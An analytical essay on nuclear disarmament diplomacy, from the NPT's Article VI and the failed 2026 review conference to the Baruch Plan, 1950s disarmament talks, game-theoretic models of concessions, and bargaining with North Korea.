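The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial agreement that includes a maximal end goal. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union controlled the drafting. Johnson (2013), in *Arms Control and Disarmament Diplomacy*, writes that states without nuclear weapons pushed for a disarmament commitment and got a watered-down one, with nobody to monitor whether the five recognised nuclear powers kept it.

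Washington and Moscow sought the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they wanted everyone else to renounce nuclear weapons. According to BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?*, the other countries received in return a right to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise in Article VI to pursue disarmament. They gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections straight away, while the nuclear powers were to disarm later. The others could ask for concessions without appearing to haggle, because they were only asking the five nuclear powers to work toward a goal those powers had already accepted.

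Their best opportunity came in 1995. The treaty had been in force for 25 years, and its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed term. The United States, its allies and Russia campaigned openly for an indefinite extension. In exchange, the conference adopted a set of principles that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of bomb material, and systematic efforts to reduce arsenals. It also strengthened the treaty's five-yearly reviews and, at the insistence of Arab states, called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

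This fits the extraction argument fairly well, although supporters of the indefinite extension would have won a vote, since more than a hundred states, a clear majority, had already sponsored it. They made concessions to avoid a vote because the treaty would have been worth less to them if dozens of unhappy members had voted against extending it. Their majority probably limited how much they had to concede.

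The states seeking concessions also accepted promises in return for the extension, and gave up most of their leverage by doing so. Once the extension was permanent, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. They could still withdraw, but most valued the assurance that their neighbours had no bomb. Diplomats finished the text of the promised test ban in 1996, but talks on bomb material never properly began, and the Middle East zone has not been created.

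At the 2000 review the nuclear powers went further and gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This was one of thirteen practical steps, which also included bringing the test ban into force and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left that treaty two years later, and the 2005 review broke down partly over whether the promises of 2000 still counted. In 2010 the members agreed on a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. They also agreed to hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012, but it did not meet. According to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), the 2010 document was the last the members managed to adopt. Frustration with this record helped persuade many of them to negotiate a separate ban on nuclear weapons in 2017.

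Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the failures in 2015, 2022 and 2026 to a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, an issue that had little to do with anyone's end goal. But in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, which was a regional issue but also part of a concession made in return for the 1995 extension and still not delivered.

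The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May, after four weeks, with no agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Viet then asked the members to agree at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

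By then, few of the disarmament demands remained. Chatham House says the five nuclear powers forced out language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, which had expired in February, had also been dropped. Campaigners quoted by InDepthNews thought the result read as if the nuclear-armed states had written it.

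So the end goal did not cause the 2026 document to fail. The other members let the five nuclear powers remove most of what followed from that goal, and the talks failed anyway. The original language might still have done harm, since the five had refused to accept it. Chatham House also suspects that another dispute would have stopped the conference if Iran had not.

The bargaining over the draft supports the demandeur argument better than the final breakdown does. Viet had warned before the conference that the treaty could lose its credibility if another conference failed, and afterwards called the outcome disastrous. RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a final document a tragedy. States that badly want a document have little leverage when the nuclear powers can do without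 one. They made concessions on the text, but the conference still ended without an agreed document.

BASIC argues that the treaty loses legitimacy when one side's obligations lag so far behind the other's. That is plausible, but no state has yet left in protest at the lack of disarmament, and Chatham House points out that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared. The partial agreement has lasted more than fifty years despite disappointment over the end goal its members wrote into it.

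### India and the test ban

India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it called discriminatory in 1968, but it did push for a ban on nuclear tests. Jawaharlal Nehru proposed halting tests in 1954, and in 1993 India and the United States co-sponsored the United Nations resolution calling for negotiations on a comprehensive ban. The talks opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member has a veto.

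India's position hardened after the 1995 extension. By early 1996 it was insisting that the treaty commit the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons by a fixed date, which they refused to do. In June India announced that it would not sign, and in August it blocked the text. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it.

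Indian officials presented the link as a matter of principle, and some outside scholars accept this. PIN (2013), a magazine from a network of negotiation researchers, traces India's refusal to its decades-old view that nuclear talks should eliminate the weapons and not "lock in the haves and the have-nots". India's suspicions were also justified. Johnson writes that the five nuclear powers entered the talks intending to normalize their own possession of nuclear weapons and to stop India, Pakistan and Israel from joining them. Governments do respond to arguments about fairness. PIN also reports a study of about 60 negotiations by Cecilia Albin's team. In the multilateral arms control talks, negotiators who followed principles such as equality and compensation tended to reach more substantial agreements.

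The link may instead have been leverage, though India's behavior seems to count against this. The nuclear powers plainly wanted India's signature, so by the demandeur argument India should have demanded something in return. But a government bargaining this way usually has a smaller concession in mind that it would accept. India could have asked for a start to disarmament talks, or for civilian technology, and it showed little interest in trading the timetable for either. None of the five powers would conceivably have agreed to a fixed date for abolition in return for one more signature.

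The evidence that India wanted to keep the option of testing is stronger. In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations at India's test site, and Washington pressed New Delhi to stop. When India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced the refusal in June 1996, she cited national security and the weapons programmes of neighbouring countries as well as the missing timetable. In May 1998 India carried out a series of nuclear tests and then declared a moratorium. That September Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India was willing to see the treaty in force within a year. Once it had the test data, India no longer made its end goal a condition, and Vajpayee did not repeat the demand for a timetable.

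The way India blocked the treaty supports the same conclusion. Britain, China and Russia had insisted that it enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, had ratified it. Indian diplomats indicated that they could have stayed out of the treaty without blocking it if its entry into force had not depended on India. They used the veto in Geneva mainly to escape pressure to sign, since blocking the treaty did not bring a disarmament timetable any closer.

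Johnson's catalogue of negotiating tactics includes rejecting a useful agreement because it falls short of an ideal, and hiding real objectives behind high-minded rhetoric. India's conduct looks like both, but India may still have believed in the principle it cited. The 1995 extension convinced many Indians that the five powers meant to keep their weapons for good. If they were right, the extension was both unjust and a reason to keep the option of testing. The nuclear powers never offered a disarmament timetable, which would have separated the two motives. India would have signed if it was acting on principle, but would have found another objection if it wanted to test.

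The treaty has still not entered into force. More than 170 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India's refusal is only one of several obstacles. Chatham House reports that many states defended the test ban at the 2026 review conference, after the United States had threatened to resume testing and accused Russia and China of conducting tests. India has kept to its moratorium on testing since 1998, although it refused to sign the treaty.

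## General disarmament proposals and stalled talks, 1946 to 1962

India made its signature on a test ban depend on a timetable for abolishing nuclear weapons. Fifty years earlier, in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union had each offered to abolish them, on terms the other refused. The two countries exchanged plans for sweeping disarmament until the early 1960s without destroying any weapons by agreement. Declassified American papers and some of Stalin's cables help to show whether demanding complete disarmament at once prevented an agreement or whether, as Krepon believed, each side expected the other to object.

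### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once this system was working. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment.

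Five days later, Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a draft convention that reversed the order. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month on Papers Past, gives his deadlines for destroying stocks and punishing violations.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | States outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months |
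| Next | The authority runs all dangerous plants, and violators face punishment without a veto | States pass laws within six months to punish violators |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | States work out international control |
| Exposed in the meantime | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If Washington then judged the controls inadequate, it would have kept the world's only nuclear arsenal. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before any inspector could check whether other countries were building them.

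Such a sequence can defeat a plan even when both sides want the final result. Suppose complete abolition is worth 4 to each state, but a state that goes first loses 10 if the other stops halfway. If *p* is the chance that the other will finish, going first is worthwhile only when 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must be above about 71 per cent. Neither government trusted the other nearly that much in 1946.

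Each delegation had serious arguments for the order it proposed. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, which would leave no time for a long debate over punishment. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected to Gromyko's bare prohibition. He recalled, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas warfare in 1925 and that all the major states had still built up large stocks of gas. Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, because no inspector could guarantee peace between governments that would not cooperate.

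Private papers suggest that officials were also competing for public approval. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram published as *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. He thought the proposal would win Moscow the moral leadership and draw attention away from inspection. He suggested responding with a still larger offer, to discuss controls on all weapons of war, and hoped this would recover the moral advantage.

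Soviet officials made similar calculations. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, warned in a letter of October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position on this point, and Stalin approved an additional paragraph on international control. But Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American bombs either.

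On 30 December ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the American energy department, says the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The recommended treaty did include a prohibition, but the Americans would not have had to comply until late in the process.

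The majority also ruled out adopting the plan in parts. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) called the majority's recommendations "interdependent and not severable" and predicted that a ban alone would fail. Moscow, in turn, insisted on a ban. When other governments discussed quotas on atomic production in 1948, Soviet diplomats had instructions to treat them as useless without a prohibition of the weapons. Both sides had therefore turned an end goal into a precondition. This probably made little difference at the time, because the Soviet Union intended to have a bomb and the United States intended to keep its own.

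### The American retreat of 1955

For years after that, Soviet delegates demanded an immediate ban on nuclear weapons, whatever happened to conventional forces or inspection. They began to drop this demand in September 1954. Negotiations followed in a subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) traced them in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the American disarmament agency.

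In March 1955 the Western governments proposed to limit American, Soviet and Chinese forces to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and British and French forces to 650,000 each. Nuclear disarmament would follow these cuts, under a single control organ. The Soviet Union instead wanted the great powers to cut their forces by a third, with earlier nuclear disarmament and two successive control organs. On 10 May it accepted the Western position on all three points. It also proposed control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of a surprise attack, and a ban on nuclear tests, which no great power had proposed before.

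The French delegate, Jules Moch, said "the whole thing looks too good to be true". Parts of the Soviet text were hard for the West to accept. It required all foreign bases to close by the end of 1957, left violations to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and restricted what inspectors could see. The Soviets also admitted in the text that a government could hide nuclear weapons from any inspectors.

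The Western majority adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May to await a summit in Geneva. At a brief meeting on 1 June, the Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, asked for a full debate on the new proposals five days later. He told reporters that the others had declined, according to Papers Past's *U.N. Sub-Committee On Arms*. At Geneva in July, Premier Nikolai Bulganin dropped the closure of bases and the two-year timetable. He added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on smaller countries' forces, which would have stopped West Germany from building its planned army of 500,000. The Western leaders did not discuss their own earlier programme. President Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies", under which the two powers would let each other fly over their territory to reduce the fear of attack, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. On 6 September the American delegate, Harold Stassen,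 placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position his government had taken before the summit, in effect withdrawing its support for proposals that Moscow had just accepted.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used the episode to test two theories of how rivals come to cooperate. Under Tit-for-Tat, a side cooperates first and then copies whatever the other side did last. Under GRIT, which the psychologist Charles Osgood devised, a side takes a series of unilateral conciliatory steps to reduce mistrust. In 1955 Moscow moved towards the Western plan, cut its forces, gave up a base in Finland and agreed to withdraw from Austria, which looked promising under either theory.

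Whether such steps can work depends on what the other government wants. In the ranking below, 4 is a government's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| It arms while the other disarms | 4 | 4 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Both arm | 2 | 3 |
| It disarms while the other arms | 1 | 1 |

These ranks can be treated as payoffs in a game that repeats without a known end. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government facing Tit-for-Tat can get 3 in every round by disarming. If it arms instead, it gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round. Disarming does at least as well as arming if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. In Deadlock, arming brings 4 and then 3 in every later round, while disarming never brings more than 2, so arming is better however much the government values later rounds and however sure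 it is that the other side will disarm.

Evangelista concluded from declassified papers that the United States did not want an agreement in 1955, which made the negotiations a game of Deadlock. One of his sources was a memorandum to Eisenhower from the defense secretary, Charles Wilson. Reagan administration officials withheld much of it in 1982, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in 1989. He attributed the failure to reach an agreement to political coalitions within governments and domestic pressure to keep arming. Neither Tit-for-Tat, which treats each state as a single player, nor GRIT, which locates the obstacle in the minds of individual leaders, accounts for these forces.

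A more charitable reading of the American retreat, that officials feared hidden bombs, explains at most part of it. Eisenhower's officials had reason for that fear, and they had begun reviewing disarmament policy in March 1955, before the Soviet offer. But the Western programme carried the same danger, since it also promised to eliminate nuclear weapons. Fear of hidden bombs also does not explain the change in troop limits. In March 1956 the Western powers proposed a ceiling of 2.5 million men for each of the three largest forces, well above the figures that Moscow had accepted the year before. That change fits Evangelista's account better than a concern with nuclear inspection.

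The Soviet Union may not have been sincere either. Clemens and Griffiths note that it was trying to prevent West German rearmament and encourage moderates in Western governments. Yet Soviet newspapers and peace organisations made surprisingly little use of the American reservation, which would have been excellent propaganda. This suggests that Moscow wanted better relations, though not necessarily the whole treaty.

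### Comprehensive plans as a reason to refuse partial ones

Over the next two years, each government called for comprehensive disarmament when the other proposed a partial measure it disliked. In November 1955 Molotov rejected Open Skies as a separate agreement. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower that Molotov had said aerial inspection would reveal so much that it would frighten people, but that Moscow might accept it within a comprehensive disarmament plan. Dulles saw some progress in this, because the Soviet Union had never before accepted aerial inspection on any terms.

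In March 1956 the Soviet Union changed course and proposed several measures that did not depend on a wider agreement, including an end to hydrogen bomb tests, a ban on atomic weapons in Germany and cuts of up to 15 per cent in military budgets. The Western delegates now complained that the plan contained no nuclear reductions. Eisenhower told Bulganin that a test ban made sense only within a larger disarmament agreement, and that scientists had not yet found adequate methods of inspection.

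Moscow softened its larger goal partway through the talks. In records of the United Nations (1956), the British delegate acknowledged that Moscow no longer required political settlements before large-scale disarmament and no longer tied nuclear cuts to conventional ones. He still objected to the Soviet position on control. The talks remained stuck, which suggests that the two dropped conditions had not been the main obstacle.

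In 1957 Soviet delegates again opened with a comprehensive plan, then announced on 30 April that they would discuss partial measures because the West was not ready for more. The West also favoured partial measures by then, but its August proposals required Moscow to accept the whole package before any part, such as a test ban, could begin. Clemens and Griffiths cite the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's judgement that this condition virtually ruled out an early agreement. Insisting on a full package of modest measures can therefore block a deal as effectively as demanding total disarmament.

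The link between a test ban and general disarmament did not last once Washington became more interested in a ban. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts agreed on what a system for monitoring a ban would need, and later that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without any larger treaty. Moscow revived the link in June 1961, when Khrushchev proposed merging the test ban talks with the general disarmament talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing less than three months later.

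### General and complete disarmament

By then both governments had publicly adopted a much larger goal. On 18 September 1959 Khrushchev asked the UN General Assembly for general and complete disarmament within four years. Under his plan, states would abolish their armies, navies, air forces and war ministries, and keep only lightly armed police. Britain's foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had outlined a more cautious three-stage plan the day before, but Khrushchev's speech overshadowed it.

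Under Khrushchev's plan, states would disband their armed forces in the second stage but destroy their nuclear weapons and missiles only in the third. International controllers would gain free access to everything once disarmament was complete. In case the West was not ready for this, he also offered smaller steps, including an inspection zone in Europe, an agreement against surprise attack and an immediate end to nuclear tests. Soviet diplomats had used the same approach at the League of Nations from 1927, proposing total disarmament first and more limited measures afterwards.

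American officials did not expect to negotiate anything on this scale. *Letter From Gates to Herter*, from the last years of the Eisenhower administration, outlines a study of what the government could usefully discuss and places both the elimination of nuclear weapons and limits on their numbers among the measures that "Should Not Be Presently Negotiated". Yet Khrushchev's speech had such an impact, according to Clemens and Griffiths, that both sides felt obliged to maintain detailed proposals for complete disarmament while they discussed more manageable subjects.

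Ten countries began negotiating on these plans in Geneva in March 1960. Relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May, and the Soviet bloc walked out in June. The following year John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on a set of principles for future talks. Disarmament would proceed in stages, and no state should gain a military advantage at any point. Inspectors would have unrestricted access, free from any veto, wherever effective verification required it. Governments should also seek early agreement on individual measures that would form part of the complete programme, without waiting for agreement on the whole. The General Assembly endorsed the principles in December 1961.

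McCloy and Zorin could not agree on whether inspectors should count the weapons that states kept. If a government declared 100 missiles but had 150, it could destroy 30 in front of inspectors and keep 120 instead of the permitted 70. Inspectors who saw only the destruction would not detect the 50 undeclared missiles. McCloy therefore wanted them to verify the remaining forces as well. Zorin replied that this would amount to legalised espionage while states were still heavily armed. McCloy left the point out of the joint statement to secure agreement and recorded the American position in a separate letter.

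American planners could not trust weapons totals that nobody had checked. Soviet leaders had reason to fear inspection because they had far fewer long-range missiles than they implied, and inspectors would have learned both the number and the locations. The American draft treaty of April 1962 proposed a compromise in which each country would divide its territory into zones and declare the weapons in each, and inspectors would examine only some zones at first. Cheating would risk discovery, but neither country would have to show inspectors its whole arsenal at once.

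The rival treaties still distributed the risks very differently. The Soviet draft of March 1962 would have eliminated all missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, along with foreign bases. The American plan would have cut these delivery systems by 30 per cent in the first stage, halved the remainder in the second and eliminated the rest in the third. If the United States began with 100 delivery systems and the Soviet Union with 40, the American plan would leave them with 70 and 28 after one stage, and 35 and 14 after two. The Soviet plan would leave both sides with none after the first stage, but it would also send American troops home while large Soviet armies remained within reach of Western Europe. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, finds the same difference over a longer period, in which the Soviet Union often called for bans on weapons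 it lacked and the United States for freezes that preserved its lead.

### The "joker" thesis

In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued that the United States and the Soviet Union designed their general disarmament plans to be refused. Each plan offered enough to attract public support but included at least one clause, which they called the "joker", that the other side could not accept. When the other side rejected it, the proposer could accuse its rival of opposing disarmament as a whole.

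Baruch's veto clause is an obvious candidate for a maximal demand that blocked agreement, but there is little sign that Stalin would have signed without it. Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts that Baruch added inspections, sanctions and an "onerous clause" to an earlier American plan. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto provision unrealistic, though Baruch gave a plausible reason for it. Gromyko's three-month deadline is a better example, since no American government would have destroyed its bombs before inspections began. Even so, dropping the deadline would not have produced a treaty while Stalin was determined to build his own bomb.

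In 1955 the Soviet Union put the Western proposals to a better test by accepting several of their main terms. A government that had included those terms in good faith should then have pressed for a final text, while one that had counted on a Soviet refusal would have needed to raise a new objection or withdraw. The American reservation looks like a withdrawal, and is the strongest evidence for Spanier and Nogee's suspicion. Bulganin's decision to replace the closure of foreign bases with a limit on smaller armies looks similar, but the Soviet Union genuinely feared German rearmament, ten years after a German invasion had killed millions of its citizens.

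The plans for complete disarmament contained too many one-sided terms for their failure to be explained by a single "joker", a clause included to ensure rejection. Clemens and Griffiths concluded that each of the Soviet plans from 1957 to 1962 was overloaded with measures that would have crippled Western security. They also found that Soviet changes in late 1961 and late 1962 narrowed the differences. In September 1962, for instance, Gromyko offered to let the two powers keep a limited number of missiles beyond the first stage, a concession that is hard to reconcile with the view that the Soviet government wanted only a refusal.

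Spanier and Nogee's thesis is also hard to disprove from the text of a proposal, because any failed plan contains something the other side rejected. A clause that one government considers essential to its safety can look like sabotage to the other. American negotiators believed they needed inspections, which Soviet leaders saw as a way to find targets. The thesis is most convincing where a government backed away from its own terms after its rival accepted them, and much weaker where each side held to the same security demand for years.

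Defenders of these talks reply that the talks trained negotiators and produced ideas that governments later used, and some evidence supports this. In 1946 scientists from all twelve countries on the UN commission, including the Soviet Union, approved a technical report that found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, although the Soviet member called most of its conclusions hypothetical. The commission's proposals for tracking nuclear material from mine to reactor anticipated later international safeguards. The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban as one item in its comprehensive plan of May 1955. Negotiators later pursued a ban separately and agreed on a partial one in 1963. The Eighteen Nation Committee, which first met in 1962 to discuss complete disarmament, later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

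Governments might have gained much of this experience from narrower talks. In 1958, experts agreed on test ban monitoring in talks limited to that technical subject. Still, the larger goal of general disarmament did not prevent that work, and it gave diplomats a reason to keep meeting when they had little else to agree on.

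## Refusing a limited deal for fear of what follows: North Korea and Iran

The disarmament plans of the 1950s would have had both superpowers give up weapons together, but North Korea and Iran have each faced a far stronger country that wanted them to give up a nuclear programme alone. A government in that position may refuse a limit it could easily tolerate because it expects the limit to leave it weaker when the next demand comes. That fear is easy to understand if the other side has already announced the next demand, but it may not be the real reason for refusing.

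### Concessions that change the balance of power

Territory is the simplest case, since land that a state gives up can help its rival win a later war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analysed two states, A and B, that divide territory repeatedly. In each round, A demands a division, and B accepts it or fights.

Suppose the whole territory yields 10 a round, and each state values a gain next round at nine tenths of the same gain now. Owning everything for ever is then worth 100. B holds three quarters of the land. It would win a war 60 per cent of the time and lose 10 by fighting, so war now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B. A demands a strip that would leave B with 70 per cent of the land, worth 7 this round, and would cut B's chance of winning a later war to 58 per cent. Giving way now and fighting next round is worth 7 + 0.9 × (58 − 10) = 50.2,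 so B gives way. But if the strip contains a mountain pass whose loss would cut B's chance to 50 per cent, giving way is worth only 7 + 0.9 × (50 − 10) = 43, and B fights.

In the first case B yields even though it knows that A will soon be back with another demand. Fearon showed more generally that A can always find a demand that B would rather accept than fight over, as long as small concessions shift the military odds only slightly. The demands may stop at a rough balance or continue until B has almost nothing, depending on how much strength each strip adds. A government therefore refuses when a single step would change the balance abruptly and A cannot bind itself not to exploit the change. The expectation of further demands does not by itself make a government refuse a small one.

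Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that the shift in power usually has to be large. In Fearon's model even a tiny jump can cause a war between patient states, but only because the losses from fighting become trivial to states that care enough about the distant future. Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fixed fraction *d* of everything at stake, and found that A's chance of winning must jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. If war destroys a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. Suppose the prize is 100 and each side would win half the time, so fighting is worth 40 to each. If a concession raised A's chance to 70 per cent, A could later insist on 56, leaving B with 44, which is more than B would get by fighting now. If the concession raised A's chance to 80 per cent, A could insist on 64, leaving B with 36, so B would fight rather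 than concede.

Some nuclear concessions are jumps of this kind. A country that ships out its whole stock of bomb material, or tells a hostile power where its nuclear plants are, may lose much of its protection within weeks. It gives up far less by pausing tests, because it can resume them.

### What the fear does to the price

In the running example, B gains 2 from the partial limit and loses 3 from a full ban. If B thinks signing the limit will lead to the ban with probability *q*, the limit is worth 2(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 2 − 5*q* to B. Without side payments, B refuses if *q* is above 0.4.

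A gains 6 from the limit and 10 from the ban, so it now values the limit at 6 + 4*q*. The joint gain is 8 − *q*, which is always positive, and splitting it evenly requires A to pay B 2 + 4.5*q*.

| Chance that the limit leads to a ban | Value of the limit to B | B's answer without a payment | Payment from A under an even split | Gain to each side after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Signs | 2 | 4 |
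| 0.2 | 1 | Signs | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Refuses | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | −3 | Refuses | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Officials who complain that B is stalling and those who complain that it is demanding too much may therefore be describing effects of the same fear. B stalls when A has nothing suitable to offer, and demands more when A does. In the last row, B demands as much for the limit as it would for the ban itself.

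A would gain by calming this fear, even though it sincerely wants the ban. If A could lower *q* from 0.5 to 0.2, its gain with side payments would rise from 3.75 to 3.9. Without side payments, its gain would rise from 0 to 6.8, because B would then sign.

The figures are based on the assumption that B is safe if it refuses. If B sees a 20 per cent chance that A will impose the ban anyway, refusing is worth −0.6, and B would accept even a limit worth −0.5. A's announced goal makes B less willing to accept the limit only to the extent that signing would make the goal easier for A to reach.

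### The assurance dilemma

B may have a more immediate fear, as South Africa's leaders did, that A will punish it even if it complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that this fear is hard to calm because the steps a government takes to make its threats believable also make its promises of restraint less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma. For instance, a president who persuades a legislature to impose sanctions may be unable to persuade it to lift them. Allies who helped apply the pressure may have larger aims and act alone. A target that admits past violations may also give its accusers new reasons to punish it.

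*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, tested part of this argument by surveying Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. Describing China as more powerful made its threats more credible to respondents but its promises to hold back less credible. A record of past restraint made the promises more credible. Respondents were more willing to give way when they believed both the threats and the promises. Because the survey measured citizens' responses to an invented crisis, it is better evidence for the psychology behind the argument than for what a cabinet would do.

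The dilemma also limits what side payments can do. For a country under sanctions, the side payment is usually sanctions relief. If B at *q* = 0.5 expects to receive only half of what A promises, A has to promise 8.5 for B to expect 4.25. An A that intends to keep that promise in full would give more than the 8 that the limit is worth to it. B might settle for a smaller promise, but A's poor reputation has narrowed the range of possible deals.

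### North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 set a nuclear-free Korean peninsula as a goal but required much less at first. North Korea froze its small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, two larger reactors under construction and the plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and arranged for a consortium to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs. North Korea had to dismantle the frozen facilities only as the new reactors were completed. It could therefore keep its main source of leverage until it had received most of what it was promised, which probably helps explain why it signed despite the stated goal.

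The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new reactors were years behind schedule by then, so each government could accuse the other of breaking the bargain.

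In the six-country talks that began in August 2003, the Bush administration demanded "complete, verifiable, irreversible dismantlement". North Korea had been able to reverse the 1994 freeze within months, but irreversible dismantlement would have removed that option before it knew whether Washington would keep its side of the deal. The talks made little progress for two years. The joint statement of September 2005 left the phrase out. North Korea still pledged to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes, but the parties agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action". The end goal stayed the same while the order of concessions changed, which suggests that the order had been the greater obstacle, although Chinese pressure on both sides may also have contributed to the agreement.

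The agreement soon stalled over a separate penalty. Days before the joint statement, the US Treasury had named a Macau bank, Banco Delta Asia, as a money-laundering concern, and North Korea lost access to about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. It shut down the Yongbyon reactor in July 2007, shortly after recovering the money. Pauly's argument about tangled punishments fits this sequence well, though North Korea may have wanted to test a bomb before making any concession.

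Libya offered a more alarming precedent. According to Cebul and colleagues, Muammar Qaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not pursue regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. In April 2018, while Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un were preparing to meet, the American national security adviser, John Bolton, said he had the "Libya model" in mind. He meant the rapid removal of equipment in 2003 and 2004, but North Korean officials pointed to what happened to Qaddafi afterwards. Trump and Vice President Mike Pence encouraged that reading by warning that Kim could meet the same end if he made no deal.

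After an angry North Korean reply, Trump cancelled the summit, then reinstated it about a week later. In Singapore that June, Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization". The remarks had nearly prevented the meeting, but Kim still endorsed the end goal in general terms, without conceding anything. Iran made its nuclear agreement with Washington four years after Qaddafi's death, as Pauly notes in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, so Qaddafi's fate did not make every government refuse to bargain.

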